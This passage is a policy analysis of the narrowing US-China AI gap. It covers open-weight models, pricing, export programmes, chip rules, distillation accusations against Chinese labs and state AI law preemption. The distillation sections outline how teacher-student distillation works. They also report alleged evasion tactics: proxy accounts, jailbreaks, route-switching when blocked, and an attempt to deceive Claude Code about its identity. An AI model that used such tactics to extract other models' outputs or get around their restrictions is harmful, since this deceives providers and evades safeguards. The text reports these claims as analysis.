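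Moonshot also sells access to Kimi K3 on its own cloud, so the free version can work as advertising for the paid one. Politics may matter too, since Xi Jinping called for "openness" in AI in July, as the South China Morning Post noted in Chow (2026), *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?*

Some American companies release open models for reasons other than being behind. Google, whose models led Arena in November 2026, also develops the open Gemma models. OpenAI released an open-weight model, which Kratsios told Biggs was among the world's most downloaded "by some metrics". Both companies keep their best models closed and give away weaker ones. Nvidia supports open models because it sells the chips that run them, while Microsoft and Google sell access to them through their cloud services. A company may therefore give away a model because it earns money from something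 else that users need.

Kratsios wanted more American companies to release open models. He mentioned federal research funding and said he hoped that start-ups such as Reflection would release open frontier models in 2026. He also told Daniel Webster that open alternatives could speed up exports of the American stack. Six months later, Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026) found that powerful American alternatives were "still limited at best" compared with the cheaper Chinese models.

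### Downloads, tokens, users and revenue

Each common measure of use leaves out a large part of the market. Tokens are the usual unit for both traffic and prices.

| Measure | What it counts | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Downloads | Copies of open-weight models that people fetch from sites such as Hugging Face | All closed models, and whether anyone runs the copies |
| Derivative models | New models that developers make by adapting open ones | Closed models, and how many people use each new model |
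| Tokens on a routing service | Traffic through companies such as OpenRouter, which connect customers to many developers' models | Models that companies run themselves, and customers who buy directly from a developer |
| Users | People who use a chat service | How much each person uses it, and software that calls a model automatically |
| Developer's revenue | What customers pay the model's developer | Free use, and payments to other companies that host an open model |

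Chinese models lead in downloads because the best American models are closed, so nobody can download them. Download counts therefore compare some of China's best models with American companies' weaker ones. This helps explain why, as Chan noted, China leads in downloads while American companies earn far more.

Token counts depend on where the tokens are counted. In late November, the headline of 刘's article reported that weekly use of Chinese models was nine times that of foreign ones, although the article found no Chinese model among the ten most capable. This suggests that models can be widely used without being the most capable, but treating the ratio as China's share of all AI use would be a mistake. Outsiders can measure traffic on a routing service much more easily than requests that customers send directly to OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. Routing services also make it easy to switch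 models, so they probably attract customers who care about price.

Chinese models could process nine times as many tokens as American models and still bring in less revenue. Suppose Chinese models process nine billion tokens at $1 per million, and American models process one billion at $10 per million. The Chinese models would bring in $9,000 and the American models $10,000. If other companies hosted two-thirds of the Chinese models' traffic and paid the developers nothing, the developers would receive only $3,000.

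User counts depend heavily on chat services and the size of their home markets. A student who asks one question a week counts as much as a programmer who uses a model all day, and a company's automated system may not count at all. American chat services are largely unavailable in China, so a Chinese service can gain many users there without drawing any away from an American one. For Kratsios's purpose, users in other countries matter more.

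American companies also use Chinese models. Tom's Hardware's *Trump administration reportedly reviving push to ban Chinese AI models* described rising adoption by American companies, which can save money and keep their data in-house by running the models themselves. According to TechCentral.ie's *Trump administration under pressure from all sides over Chinese AI surge* (2026), many companies preferred Chinese models to stronger but more expensive American ones. The scale of adoption is unclear from these descriptions, but officials took the trend seriously. Basira, citing Axios, reported that the White House had considered making American companies liable for security breaches if they used Chinese models.

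In an answer to Sarah McBride, a Delaware Democrat, Kratsios complained of an "unfortunate overemphasis" on evaluating a few frontier models. He predicted that AI would spread mostly through smaller models that companies adapt to specific uses with their own data. Developers can adapt open-weight models more freely than closed ones, so if he is right, use could grow fastest among open models, where Biggs said China was starting to lead.

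### How much cheaper Chinese models are

Chinese models are often much cheaper than the best American ones, but their price advantage over American models of similar quality is smaller. When CAISI compared costs in its evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, it excluded American models that performed significantly worse or cost significantly more per token, which left only OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini. DeepSeek's model cost less than GPT-5.4 mini on five of seven benchmarks, and its cost ranged from 53% less to 41% more.

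The results vary because DeepSeek charged more than OpenAI for new input but less for cached input and output. Input is the text a customer sends to the model, and output is the text the model produces. Companies give a discount on cached input, which the model has already processed. Per million tokens, DeepSeek charged $1.74 for new input, $0.0145 for cached input and $3.48 for output. OpenAI charged $0.75, $0.075 and $4.50.

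The table applies these prices to three invented jobs, assuming that both models use the same number of tokens.

| Job | New input | Cached input | Output | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GPT-5.4 mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summarising long documents | 200,000 | 0 | 5,000 | 37 cents | 17 cents |
| Solving a hard mathematics problem | 1,000 | 0 | 50,000 | 18 cents | 23 cents |
| Editing a large program | 50,000 | 2 million | 50,000 | 29 cents | 41 cents |

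DeepSeek is more than twice as expensive for the summaries but 30% cheaper for the programming job, where the model rereads the same text many times. One model may also need more tokens than the other to reach the same answer. CAISI accounted for this by measuring the total cost of each task, but it included only tasks that both models solved, so the comparison leaves out the cost of failed tasks, which could matter more to a customer than a difference of a few cents.

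Estimates of Kimi K3's price advantage vary widely. Axios put its cost about 40% below that of its American rivals, and Just Security's *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models* (2026) called its price dramatically lower than those of comparable models. But Chris McGuire told the Council on Foreign Relations that Moonshot's price of $3 per million tokens was higher than that of some versions of Anthropic's and OpenAI's flagship models. All three could be right, since American companies sell each generation of models in several sizes, and Kimi K3 can be cheaper than the largest version but more expensive than a smaller one.

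Kimi K3 is free to download, but running it costs money. Even at half a byte each, its 2.8 trillion parameters take up 1.4 terabytes of memory, almost 90 times as much as a laptop with 16 gigabytes has. McGuire pointed out that customers have to run it on advanced chips in data centres, and that American companies make almost all of these chips. Nvidia can therefore still gain business when a customer switches from OpenAI to a Chinese model.

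### Huawei's 5G exports and the American AI Exports Program

Kratsios sought to counter Chinese open models by selling the whole American AI stack abroad. He told the hearing that the planned export programme would offer "modular AI stack packages" that other countries could use to build AI systems under their own control. He wanted to avoid a repeat of Huawei's 5G exports, which had succeeded even though, he said, better Western alternatives existed.

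If Huawei won 5G customers despite better alternatives, its success suggests that price, financing and timing can matter more than quality. That supports having an export programme, but it also gives reason to doubt Kratsios's later claim to Webster that "because we have the best stack in the world, everyone wants it".

China is also in a weaker position in AI than it was in 5G. Huawei could supply the physical 5G network, which was expensive to replace, but it can't make enough AI chips even for China. Countries that adopt a Chinese model will often run it on American chips, and they can switch models much more easily than they could replace a network. The comparison with 5G would be more accurate if Huawei had enough chips to export.

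In April 2026 the Commerce Department invited groups of companies to propose export packages (*Department of Commerce Begins Inaugural Call for Proposals*, 2026). Each package had to include chips, data, models, cybersecurity and applications, and Simpson Thacher's *U.S. Commerce Department Invites Proposals for American AI Exports Program* (2026) noted that Chinese companies and technology were excluded. Customers therefore can't buy Nvidia's chips with a Chinese open model through the programme.

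Companies submitted 78 applications to the US AI Export Program by the June deadline. Commerce official David Fogel said this was three times as many as expected, but officials also worried about having too few staff, according to IANS's *US AI Export Program Sees 78 Applications in China Tech Race* (2026).

On 16 November the department approved 33 packages under the programme's new name, the American SI Exports Program (SI stands for "Super Intelligence"). *Microsoft, IBM, Snowflake Among Firms Led By Indian American CEOs* (Free Press Journal, 2026) counts 19 lead companies and says that selection brings government support but not an export contract. American trade officials will offer the packages to foreign buyers. *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia* (Stan, 2026) reports that the companies also get faster reviews of export licences and priority referrals for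 federal financing. A second route opened on 30 November for companies that already have a particular deal in view and don't need to offer the full stack.

By early December 2026, ten months after Kratsios's testimony, the programme had produced a catalogue and a way to apply for help with individual deals. The approvals may lead to large sales but are not sales themselves.

In *It's Not Too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program*, Winter-Levy and Tawil (2026) warned in June against using the programme to approve deals that companies would make anyway. Such deals are hard to rule out. Salesforce, for example, says its technology already supports government work in more than 30 countries, so some of its future foreign sales would probably have happened without the programme. A fair test would be whether the programme wins customers who would otherwise have chosen Chinese technology.

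The biggest recent export announcement came a week after the approvals, when the Commerce Department (2026) agreed to authorise up to 300,000 advanced chips for Qatar through 2028, including 200,000 for data centres that American companies operate. If these chips are as powerful as the average Nvidia chip of 2026, all 300,000 would equal about 1.2 million H100s, more than Huawei's expected output for that year. But the deal should not be counted as a result of the export programme, because the department presented it as a successor to Trump's 2025 agreement with Qatar and did not mention the programme.

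Another Commerce rule that month, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), restricts chip exports to foreign data centres that rent large amounts of computing to Chinese companies. It also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for American companies that meet reporting requirements. The same rule formally withdrew Biden's diffusion rule, which Kratsios had called "disastrous". According to the new rule, the government had never enforced the diffusion rule, so any harm it did to American exports must have come from companies and governments expecting it to take effect.

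### The July 2026 dispute over Chinese open models

Kimi K3's release revived an argument within the administration about restricting Chinese models. Basira reported that the year before, the Commerce Department had considered adding Chinese AI laboratories to the Entity List, which restricts American exports to listed companies. TechRadar's *The US almost blacklisted DeepSeek for contributing to China's military and intelligence* said that the White House had held back from listing DeepSeek to avoid raising tensions with China. After Kimi K3 came out, Axios reported new discussions about a ban, though some officials preferred to publicise the security risks of Chinese models and encourage American open ones.

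David Sacks objected publicly on 19 July, accusing the leading closed laboratories, which he called a "duopoly" in revenue from AI models, of wanting the government to remove their open-source competition. Days later, Kratsios accused the Chinese company Moonshot of distilling American models on a large scale to catch up, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said sanctions and the Entity List were possible responses, according to Lawfare. In January, Kratsios had described open release as the strategy of a country with inferior models.

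On 24 July, 25 companies including Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta published a letter against "premature restrictions" on open-weight models. *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter* (James, 2026) reported that none of them sold access to a closed frontier model. OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed later, which makes it harder to dismiss the letter as an attack on them. Anthropic did not sign, but its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company had never called for a ban on open-weight models. *Technology Coalition Urges U.S. to Avoid Premature Open-Weight AI Limits* (EconoTimes, 2026) reported that more than 270 organisations had signed by 3 August.

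The South China Morning Post's *Nvidia, Palantir, Meta warn about ‘premature restrictions’ of open-weight models* (Chow, 2026) summarised the letter as a warning about driving users to Chinese systems. But Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict* noted that the letter did not mention China. The closest wording quoted in *Nvidia and 20-plus companies warn against ‘premature restrictions’ of open-weight models* (Su, 2026) was that restrictions might "drive innovation overseas". It was reasonable to infer that the letter meant China, but leaving China out let the companies defend open models in general without having to defend Chinese ones.

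Supporters of restrictions had a real security concern, because a user with a model's parameters can remove its safeguards. McGuire thought this could become dangerous once open models matched the hacking skills of Anthropic's Mythos. But a ban would be hard to enforce because people can download and copy the models. It also wouldn't stop companies in other countries from using them, so even if it protected American developers at home, they would still face the same competition abroad.

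The two sides were partly talking about different things. McGuire said that nobody in Washington was pushing to ban open-weight models, and that the concern was Chinese models, most of which happen to be open. The administration drew the same distinction. Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026) said it backed open-weight models while accusing Moonshot of theft. The Decoder's *US reportedly favors selective bans over blanket restrictions on Chinese open-weight models*, citing The New York Times, said that the White House preferred banning particular Chinese open-weight models to banning all of them.

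The companies got most of what they wanted that summer. In August the White House left open models out of its AI framework, which relies on voluntary cooperation from developers, according to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026). Joseph Hoefer, a lobbyist, told Axios that the framework "was never going to be the right tool" for the Chinese models Kimi K3 and Alibaba's Qwen. The November export rule limits the American chips that Chinese companies can rent, which makes it harder for them to train new models but leaves Americans free to use existing ones.

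### Whether China can gain users while its models trail

China can gain users with weaker models, and by some measures it already has. Many tasks don't need the best model, so a customer may reasonably choose one that is several months behind but cheaper or easier to adapt. Ding's argument about the spread of technology could therefore favour China even if American companies keep inventing the best models.

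More users may not make China the stronger AI power. A company that downloads a free model may never pay the developer and may run the model on American chips. China would gain more if those users later bought Chinese cloud services or hardware, but its chip shortage limits how much it can sell. Chinese laboratories still earn far too little to cover their capital spending, so for now they depend on investors, parent companies and the state to fund the next models they give away.

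## Why the gap narrowed

In his January statement, Kratsios (2026) said the country needed "renewed effort" because the gap was narrowing, but he didn't say why it had narrowed. He credited Trump with "first steps" on AI in his first term and with recommitting the country to leadership in 2025, and he skipped the years between. A listener could easily conclude that the Biden administration had let the lead shrink. Kratsios came closer to saying so in the September 2025 version, which the Senate Commerce Committee (2025) published. Just before the sentence about the gap, he listed "removing barriers" first among the things Trump did on returning to office.

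Written out in full, the argument has four premises:

1. The United States had a comfortable lead in AI in 2020.
2. By 2024 the gap had narrowed significantly.
3. It narrowed because American policy in those years held American developers back or failed to support them.
4. A change of policy along the lines of the AI Action Plan would stop the narrowing or reverse it.

Kratsios stated the first two premises and implied the others. The first two hold for language models, whether the gap is measured by scores on public tests or in months. But the gap in private investment grew, and the gap in compute probably did too.

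His argument could hold without the third premise, because a country has a reason to try harder whenever a rival gains on it, whoever is at fault. But whether removing rules is the right remedy depends on why the gap narrowed. It helps if rules were slowing American companies down, but may do little if Chinese companies caught up through better engineering or by copying.

### American policy between 2020 and 2024

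Biden's policies can't explain the early narrowing of the gap. China overtook the United States in AI journal papers in 2017, Trump's first year in office. In March 2021, about six weeks after Biden succeeded Trump, the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence reported that the American lead had already shrunk to a few years.

Biden's main AI measure was Executive Order 14110 of 30 October 2023, which the White House's *National Security Memorandum on AI* later supplemented. The order required companies to tell the government when they trained a model with more than 10^26 calculations, about 300 times as many as GPT-3 needed, and to share their safety test results, but it did not require them to ask permission. Few if any models released by the end of 2024 were trained with that many calculations, and Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office.

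There is no sign that rules slowed American developers enough to cut the Chinese lag from 14 months to six, though developers might have moved faster with lighter rules. American models improved quickly: the best American score on MMMU, the test that includes images, rose from 59% to 78% during 2024. American AI companies also received more than four times as much private investment that year as in 2020. Slow permits for power plants and grid connections are a more plausible cause of delay, but they are an older problem and did not stop American companies from building far more computing capacity than their Chinese rivals.

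A more persuasive criticism of Biden is that he did too little to slow China down. After the October 2022 chip controls, Nvidia designed the H800 for Chinese customers. It was an H100 with slower connections to other chips, and Nvidia could sell it legally until the administration tightened the rules a year later. DeepSeek trained its V3 model on H800s. But Kratsios was in a weak position to make this criticism in January 2026, when he was defending sales of a better chip, the H200, to China.

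### Published research and open American models

Chinese developers could learn much of what they needed from work that American companies had published. In 2017 Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind nearly all large language models, and in 2020 OpenAI described GPT-3's design. American companies became more secretive after that, and OpenAI did not disclose GPT-4's size. But in 2023 Meta released two generations of its Llama models, whose parameters and design developers everywhere could study. The Chinese start-up 01.AI used Llama's design for its first model that year, and DeepSeek said that its first language model largely followed the same design.

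Both companies still trained their models from scratch, but Llama saved them experiments, which are a large part of the cost of a new model. Epoch AI has estimated that most of OpenAI's computing in 2024 went to experiments and other research rather than to the final training of the models it released. Suppose a company spends $200 million trying ten designs at $20 million each, and one works. A follower who knows which one worked can skip the other nine and spend $20 million, plus the cost of its own mistakes.

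This explanation fits the timing well, since the lag shrank most in 2024, after Llama's release. But it doesn't support the argument for renewed effort, because Meta chose to publish its models, and only a restriction on American companies would have prevented that. Kratsios has good reasons for wanting these companies to release more open models, but doing so will also help followers.

American companies now benefit from Chinese models too. O'Brien (2026) noted in *Trump administration vows crackdown on Chinese companies 'exploiting' AI models* that the American company Anysphere had built the latest version of its coding tool, Cursor, on a model from the Chinese company Moonshot.

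### DeepSeek's engineering and the $5.6 million figure

The DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report describes how DeepSeek trained a strong model on limited hardware. V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion to process each token, so each token requires about an eighteenth as much computation as it would in a dense model of the same size. DeepSeek did most of the calculations with 8-bit numbers instead of the usual 16-bit ones, which take twice the memory. It also scheduled the work so that chips could calculate while waiting for data from one another, which partly made up for the slow connections between its H800 chips.

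DeepSeek then published the cost, assuming a rental price of $2 an hour for each chip.

| Stage | H800 hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Main training, on 14.8 trillion tokens | 2,664,000 | $5.33 million |
| Training on longer texts | 119,000 | $0.24 million |
| Final training to follow instructions and reason | 5,000 | $0.01 million |
| Total | 2,788,000 | $5.58 million |

DeepSeek trained V3 in about 2.8 million chip-hours, or about 57 days on its 2,048 chips. Meta reported using 11 times as many hours, 30.8 million on H100s, for the largest Llama 3.1 model, released five months earlier. V3 was at least as good on most of the tests that DeepSeek ran. Part of the reduction came from a mixture-of-experts design that American companies also knew about, but the reduction was a real gain in efficiency.

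The $5.6 million covers only the rent of chips for V3's 57-day training run. DeepSeek said that the figure left out earlier research and experiments with designs, methods and data. It also leaves out salaries and the price of buying the chips, which would have been many times higher than the rent. In their joint advisory of September 2026, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns*, the US security agencies NSA, CISA and FBI called the figure misleading because, they said, it excluded the true cost of data that DeepSeek had obtained by distilling American models. They may be right, but the worst confusion came from people who compared the cost of one training run with American companies' whole budgets.

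Other Chinese laboratories have made similar gains. Chan told Congress that Z.ai had adopted a DeepSeek method for reducing the computation needed for long texts, and that Moonshot had designed Kimi K2 Thinking to run with 4-bit numbers. He thought American developers also pursued efficiency, but Chinese developers depended on it because they were short of chips.

Chinese developers still depend on American hardware despite better engineering. Uren (2026) wrote in *U.S. Vows to Fight Distillation Attacks* that V4 came out late because DeepSeek had failed to train it on Huawei's chips, as had happened with R2, and had to use Nvidia's. DeepSeek said that V4 trailed the best models by about three to six months. Chips bought before the controls tightened, or smuggled or rented since, therefore help explain how Chinese developers stayed close. But access to chips can't explain why the gap narrowed,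 because Chinese developers had better access in 2020, when they were further behind.

### How distillation works

Distillation uses a strong model, the teacher, to improve a weaker one, the student. A developer without access to the teacher's parameters usually works in four steps:

1. It collects requests in the areas where the student is weak.
2. It sends them to the teacher and saves the answers, along with any reasoning the teacher shows.
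3. It throws out bad answers, for example by running the computer code to see if it works.
4. It trains the student to predict the saved answers one token at a time.

In the last step, the training program adjusts the student's parameters to reduce this quantity, added up over all the saved text:

loss = −ln(probability that the student gave to the teacher's next token)

If the student gives the right token a probability of 10%, the loss is 2.3. Once the probability rises to 90%, the loss is 0.1, and the student will usually write what the teacher wrote.

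The method can work with little data. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals as chip curbs bite* (2026), a Reuters investigation of more than 300 Chinese documents, described how researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1. They translated the answers with another OpenAI model and used the resulting 10,750 examples to train Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B further. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that the attraction was that a team can save the answer to an expensive query and reuse it indefinitely.

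A student still learns only part of what the teacher can do. It isn't trained on questions the developer never asked or the teacher refused to answer. It usually learns only from the tokens the teacher chose, because outsiders usually can't see the probabilities the teacher gave to every possible next token. American companies also often hide the reasoning behind an answer. A student with weaker general training may be unable to use even a good answer.

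Small imperfections matter more in long tasks. A teacher that gets each step right 99.9% of the time completes a 100-step task without a mistake in about 90% of attempts, while a student that gets each step right 99% of the time does so in only 37%. The student also has few examples of how to recover from mistakes, because it learned from successful answers. This could help explain why DeepSeek V4 Pro did so well at mathematics but much worse at rewriting programs and hacking, though a shortage of computing power for training on long tasks would have the same effect.

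The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* applied this reasoning to Kimi K3, which was strong on general tests but weak at hacking. Anthropic blocks advanced hacking requests, so a collection of Claude's answers would contain few good examples. This is a reasonable guess, but Moonshot may simply have put less effort into hacking. Zhipu's newest open-weight model is also a counterexample. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report with the House select committee on China, wrote that an American developer found in September that the model was comparable at building complete cyber exploits to Anthropic's Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had considered too dangerous for general release five months earlier. Zhipu either got past the American companies' blocks or learned the skill some other way.

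### Kratsios's memorandum and the Chinese reply

Accusations of distillation started with V3 and R1. O'Brien recalled that David Sacks said in 2025 there was "substantial evidence" that DeepSeek had distilled OpenAI's models. DeepSeek later told the referees of a paper in *Nature* that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning from OpenAI's models, although its web training data would have included some AI-written text.

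In February 2026, according to Uren, Anthropic said that Chinese laboratories had held 16 million exchanges with Claude through 24,000 fraudulent accounts, and Google described a campaign of 100,000 queries to Gemini. If an average exchange produced 1,000 tokens, Anthropic's total would be 16 billion tokens, about a thousandth of the text DeepSeek used to train V3. Distilled answers therefore can't be the source of most of these models' knowledge. They probably matter most near the end of training, when developers train a model with broad knowledge to reason well and follow instructions.

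On 23 April 2026 Kratsios signed NSTM-4, a memorandum to federal agencies that accused foreign entities "principally based in China" of deliberate, industrial-scale distillation. He wrote that they used tens of thousands of proxy accounts to avoid detection and used jailbreaks, which are requests designed to get around a model's restrictions. He promised that the government would share information with American companies, help them coordinate and develop best practices with them. He also promised that it would "explore a range of measures" to hold foreign actors accountable, as quoted in Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*.

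Kratsios wrote in his April memorandum that distilled models "do not replicate the full performance of the original", as Defense One (2026) reported. He also warned that distillation let foreign companies release products that appeared comparable on select benchmarks at a fraction of the cost, according to ASIS International, an association of security professionals. If he was right, public tests exaggerate how far the gap has narrowed. He did not say how much of the narrowing distillation explained, and he had not mentioned distillation when he told Congress about the narrowing in January.

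The Chinese embassy in Washington called the accusations "pure slander", Uren reported. Foreign Ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun told reporters in Beijing that they were groundless and smeared the achievements of China's AI industry. Chinese officials were more conciliatory in July, when American officials raised the subject at talks in Chengdu. A US official told Reuters that the Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique and made no firm commitments, but were open to acting where it amounted to intellectual property theft.

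The legal position is less clear than either government suggested. Distillation is legal, and companies commonly use it to make smaller versions of their own models. OpenAI and Anthropic restrict the use of their models' output to build competing models, so a company that uses it that way may be breaking a contract. Using false accounts makes the company's position worse but still isn't the same as stealing the model.

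### The accusation against Moonshot

Kratsios made a more specific accusation in a post on X on 22 July, the week after Moonshot released Kimi K3. He said that the company had distilled Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to build Kimi K3, and that it had run a "sophisticated internal platform" for distilling American models, switching between access methods to avoid detection. Chow (2026), in *Trump tech official accuses China’s Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic*, reported that Kratsios presented no evidence that Fable's output had gone into Kimi K3, and that researchers disagreed about whether the timing allowed it.

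Randy Xian, a Moonshot employee, mocked the US accusation of IP theft. He wrote that Fable went public on 1 July and Kimi K3 on 15 July, so the accusation would mean Moonshot had trained a frontier model "in JUST 15 DAYS". *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026), which quotes Xian, also quotes AI experts who called the American claims "political" and "reckless" and pointed out that nobody holds copyright in a model's output.

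Xian's reply is good evidence that Moonshot did not build Kimi K3 mainly from Fable's answers, but Moonshot may still have used some. A developer can add distilled answers in the last stage of training, which took only 5,000 of the 2.8 million chip-hours DeepSeek reported for V3. Xian's argument from the dates also depends on nobody at Moonshot having had earlier access to Fable.

Kratsios also accused Moonshot of obtaining banned chips. Stan (2026), in *White House*, quoted him as saying in the same post that Moonshot had acquired servers with Nvidia's GB300, a banned Blackwell chip, and "accessed GB300s in Thailand, likely to train its AI models". Kratsios said "likely" because he was inferring what Moonshot used the chips for. Stan reported that Nvidia's chief executive disagreed with the White House.

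If both accusations are true, distillation is only part of the reason Kimi K3 was so good. A model with 2.8 trillion parameters takes a huge amount of computing power to train, whatever its developer puts in the training data. A company that could get everything it needed from Claude's answers would also have had little reason to risk using banned chips.

### The September advisory

In their September 2026 advisory, NSA, CISA and FBI wrote that six Chinese companies (DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai) had taken billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. The companies allegedly bought access through middlemen called "transfer stations", shared premium subscriptions among teams of developers and switched automatically to another route when an American company blocked one. According to the agencies,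 MiniMax also tried to trick Anthropic's Claude Code into believing it was a MiniMax product.

The agencies went further than Kratsios had in April and called distillation the "core" of these companies' development, "not merely a supplement". They inferred this from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns, but that evidence shows only that the companies found distillation valuable. Showing that it was central would require knowing how good the models would have been without it. Just Security had made the same distinction in the spring, when it noted that the public record did not yet show how central distillation was to any one laboratory.

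Some of the advisory's details are also odd. The agencies list GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train V3 and R1, but OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, after that period and months after the original V3 and R1 came out. The agencies may have meant later versions, such as V3.1 and V3.2, but then the dates are wrong. Their list for Moonshot includes gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model that OpenAI gives away. These problems don't disprove the main accusation, which fits the American companies' own reports, but they are a reason not to rely on the advisory's details.

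China's Ministry of Commerce replied on 9 September. Its spokesperson called distillation a neutral technique that developers around the world use, including American ones, and accused Washington of a double standard. According to *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026), a report in the state-run Global Times, the ministry also threatened countermeasures if the United States acted against Chinese companies. The technique is common, as the spokesperson said, but that doesn't answer the charge about false accounts and proxies.

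### The main cause or one of several

A US official familiar with the Chengdu talks told Reuters in November 2026 that Washington considered industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' work disagreed, saying it was only one factor alongside advances in engineering, algorithms, data and model design. All three were anonymous, and both sides had an interest in the answer. Later that month, the House Homeland Security Committee took a view close to the official's, concluding that much of China's "apparent progress" rested on capabilities extracted from American models.

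The dates suggest that distillation was not the main cause of the narrowing in the years Kratsios discussed. The agencies trace the campaigns to late 2024 at the earliest, and the one against Claude Fable 5 to 2026, but Chinese developers had already passed GPT-4 by May 2024. Their campaigns may have begun earlier than the agencies could show, and smaller projects certainly used ChatGPT's answers in 2023. Still, published methods, open models and better engineering explain the narrowing up to 2024 more easily, without assuming anything secret.

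Distillation could matter much more for what came afterwards. The Chinese lag has stayed at roughly six to nine months on general tests since 2024, even though American companies have had far more computing power and have released models faster. Taking answers from each new American model is a cheap way to keep up, but it can't be the whole explanation. In October, Kimi K3.1 Pro scored higher than every American model that Artificial Analysis tested on Terminal-Bench 4.0, which would be unlikely if it had merely copied those models. Chan, who thought the campaigns were serious and wanted to stop them, told Congress in April that they "do not fully explain" Chinese progress, and the evidence since then supports him.

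### If distillation matters a great deal

A company that depends on distillation can stay close to the leader but can't overtake it, because it can't copy a good answer to a problem that no American model has solved. The Shanghai researchers warned that relying too much on distillation could leave developers dependent on breakthroughs by others. The limit isn't absolute, since a student model can learn different skills from several teachers and improve further by practising on problems whose answers a program can check. To get ahead in general, though, its developer would need its own ideas and computing power.

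In that case, removing rules on American companies would not lengthen their lead in time. Suppose that a Chinese company always needs four months to collect a new model's answers and train on them. If lighter regulation doubled the speed of American progress, the Chinese company would also improve twice as fast and stay four months behind, because each new American model would give it better answers to train on. The gap in points would double, which matters to a customer who needs the best model.

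To lengthen the lag, policies would have to make American models harder to copy. In their advisory, the agencies recommended that companies watch for suspicious accounts and subtly alter their answers to suspected distillers. Chan told O'Brien that separating distillers' requests from ordinary ones would be like "looking for needles in an enormous haystack". Altered answers could also harm honest customers whom a company wrongly suspected. Companies could also delay a model's release, but they would earn less from it.

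Restricting chips would also help, because a student model still needs computing power to train. Uren complained that Kratsios had left chip controls out of his memorandum, and suggested that the White House might not have wanted a dispute before Trump's planned meeting with Xi. *AI Distillation Attacks*, by the AI policy think tank IAPS, also called for measures to address the link between distillation and advanced chips.

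Just Security reported that American companies were sharing little information about distillation because they weren't sure what antitrust law allowed them to tell competitors. Clearer guidance would let Anthropic, for example, warn OpenAI about a network of false accounts while it was still in use.

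## What Kratsios asked Congress for and what followed

In his written statement, Kratsios made one direct request, that Congress work with the administration to give American innovators "regulatory clarity and certainty". He made more specific requests in his answers to members, according to Lima-Strong's transcript. He wanted a national framework that would override some state AI laws, and money for AI research, the Genesis Mission and small nuclear reactors. He also suggested that Congress revisit the environmental laws that govern construction.

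Kratsios asked for no new powers over chip exports, although restricting chips is one of the few ways Congress can directly slow Chinese developers. When Scott Franklin, a Florida Republican, and Rich McCormick asked about export law, he said the government already had the tools it needed.

### One national rule in place of fifty

Kratsios did not explain why a shrinking lead made a national framework necessary, but Trump had done so about five weeks earlier. In Executive Order 14365, which the government printed in the Federal Register as *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Trump wrote that the United States was in a race with adversaries for supremacy in AI. To win, he argued, American companies had to be free of "cumbersome regulation", and 50 different sets of state rules stood in their way. He gave four main instructions:

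- The attorney general must set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court.
- The commerce secretary must identify "onerous" state laws within 90 days, after consulting Kratsios and other advisers.
- States with such laws must lose some federal broadband money, as far as the law allows.
- Kratsios and David Sacks must draft a law for Congress that overrides conflicting state laws.

The draft law could not override state laws on child safety, most state laws on data centres, or rules about a state's own use of AI. Kratsios cited these exceptions twice at the hearing, the second time after Don Beyer, a Virginia Democrat, objected to the lawsuits and the threat to broadband money. But the exceptions cover only the draft law, so the order does not stop the task force from suing over a state's child-safety law or the commerce secretary from calling one onerous.

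Kratsios's main argument for a single rule was that a patchwork of state laws favours "deep-pocketed" technology companies over start-ups. The argument is sound because the cost of reading a law and proving compliance doesn't grow much with the size of the company. If 20 states' laws each required $50,000 of legal work a year, the total would be $1 million. That is 10% of a start-up's $10 million annual budget, but only 0.01% of a larger company's $10 billion budget.

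It is less clear that start-ups faced anything like 50 sets of rules. BusinessGhana's *The race to regulate AI sparks shutdown* (2025) reported that 38 states had passed more than 100 AI laws that year, mainly on deepfakes, disclosure and government use of AI. It also cited a study that found 69% of those laws put no requirements on AI developers. About 30 did, and some of the most prominent state rules spare small companies. California's law on catastrophic risks, for example, puts its heaviest duties on frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. A start-up that used AI to screen job applicants had more reason to worry, because Colorado's law against algorithmic discrimination covered companies that use AI as well as those that develop it.

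Big companies also wanted to get rid of the state laws. *Congress Again Drops Bid to Block State AI Laws*, the employment law firm Fisher Phillips' account of the 2025 attempts, said that technology companies and AI developers had hoped for a federal standard that would override the patchwork of state laws. Those laws may cost big companies proportionally less than they cost start-ups, but the big companies evidently didn't see them as an advantage.

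### The defence of state laws

Zoe Lofgren objected to stopping the states from protecting people while Congress passed nothing itself. She told Kratsios that she was not defending every state AI law, and recalled that California's governor had vetoed one bill, with the support of the state's delegation in Congress, because it went too far. She thought Trump's order was unconstitutional and pointed out that 36 state attorneys general from both parties had written to oppose hasty federal preemption, the legal term for overriding state law. Florida's Republican governor, Ron DeSantis, had also said that an executive order couldn't override state law.

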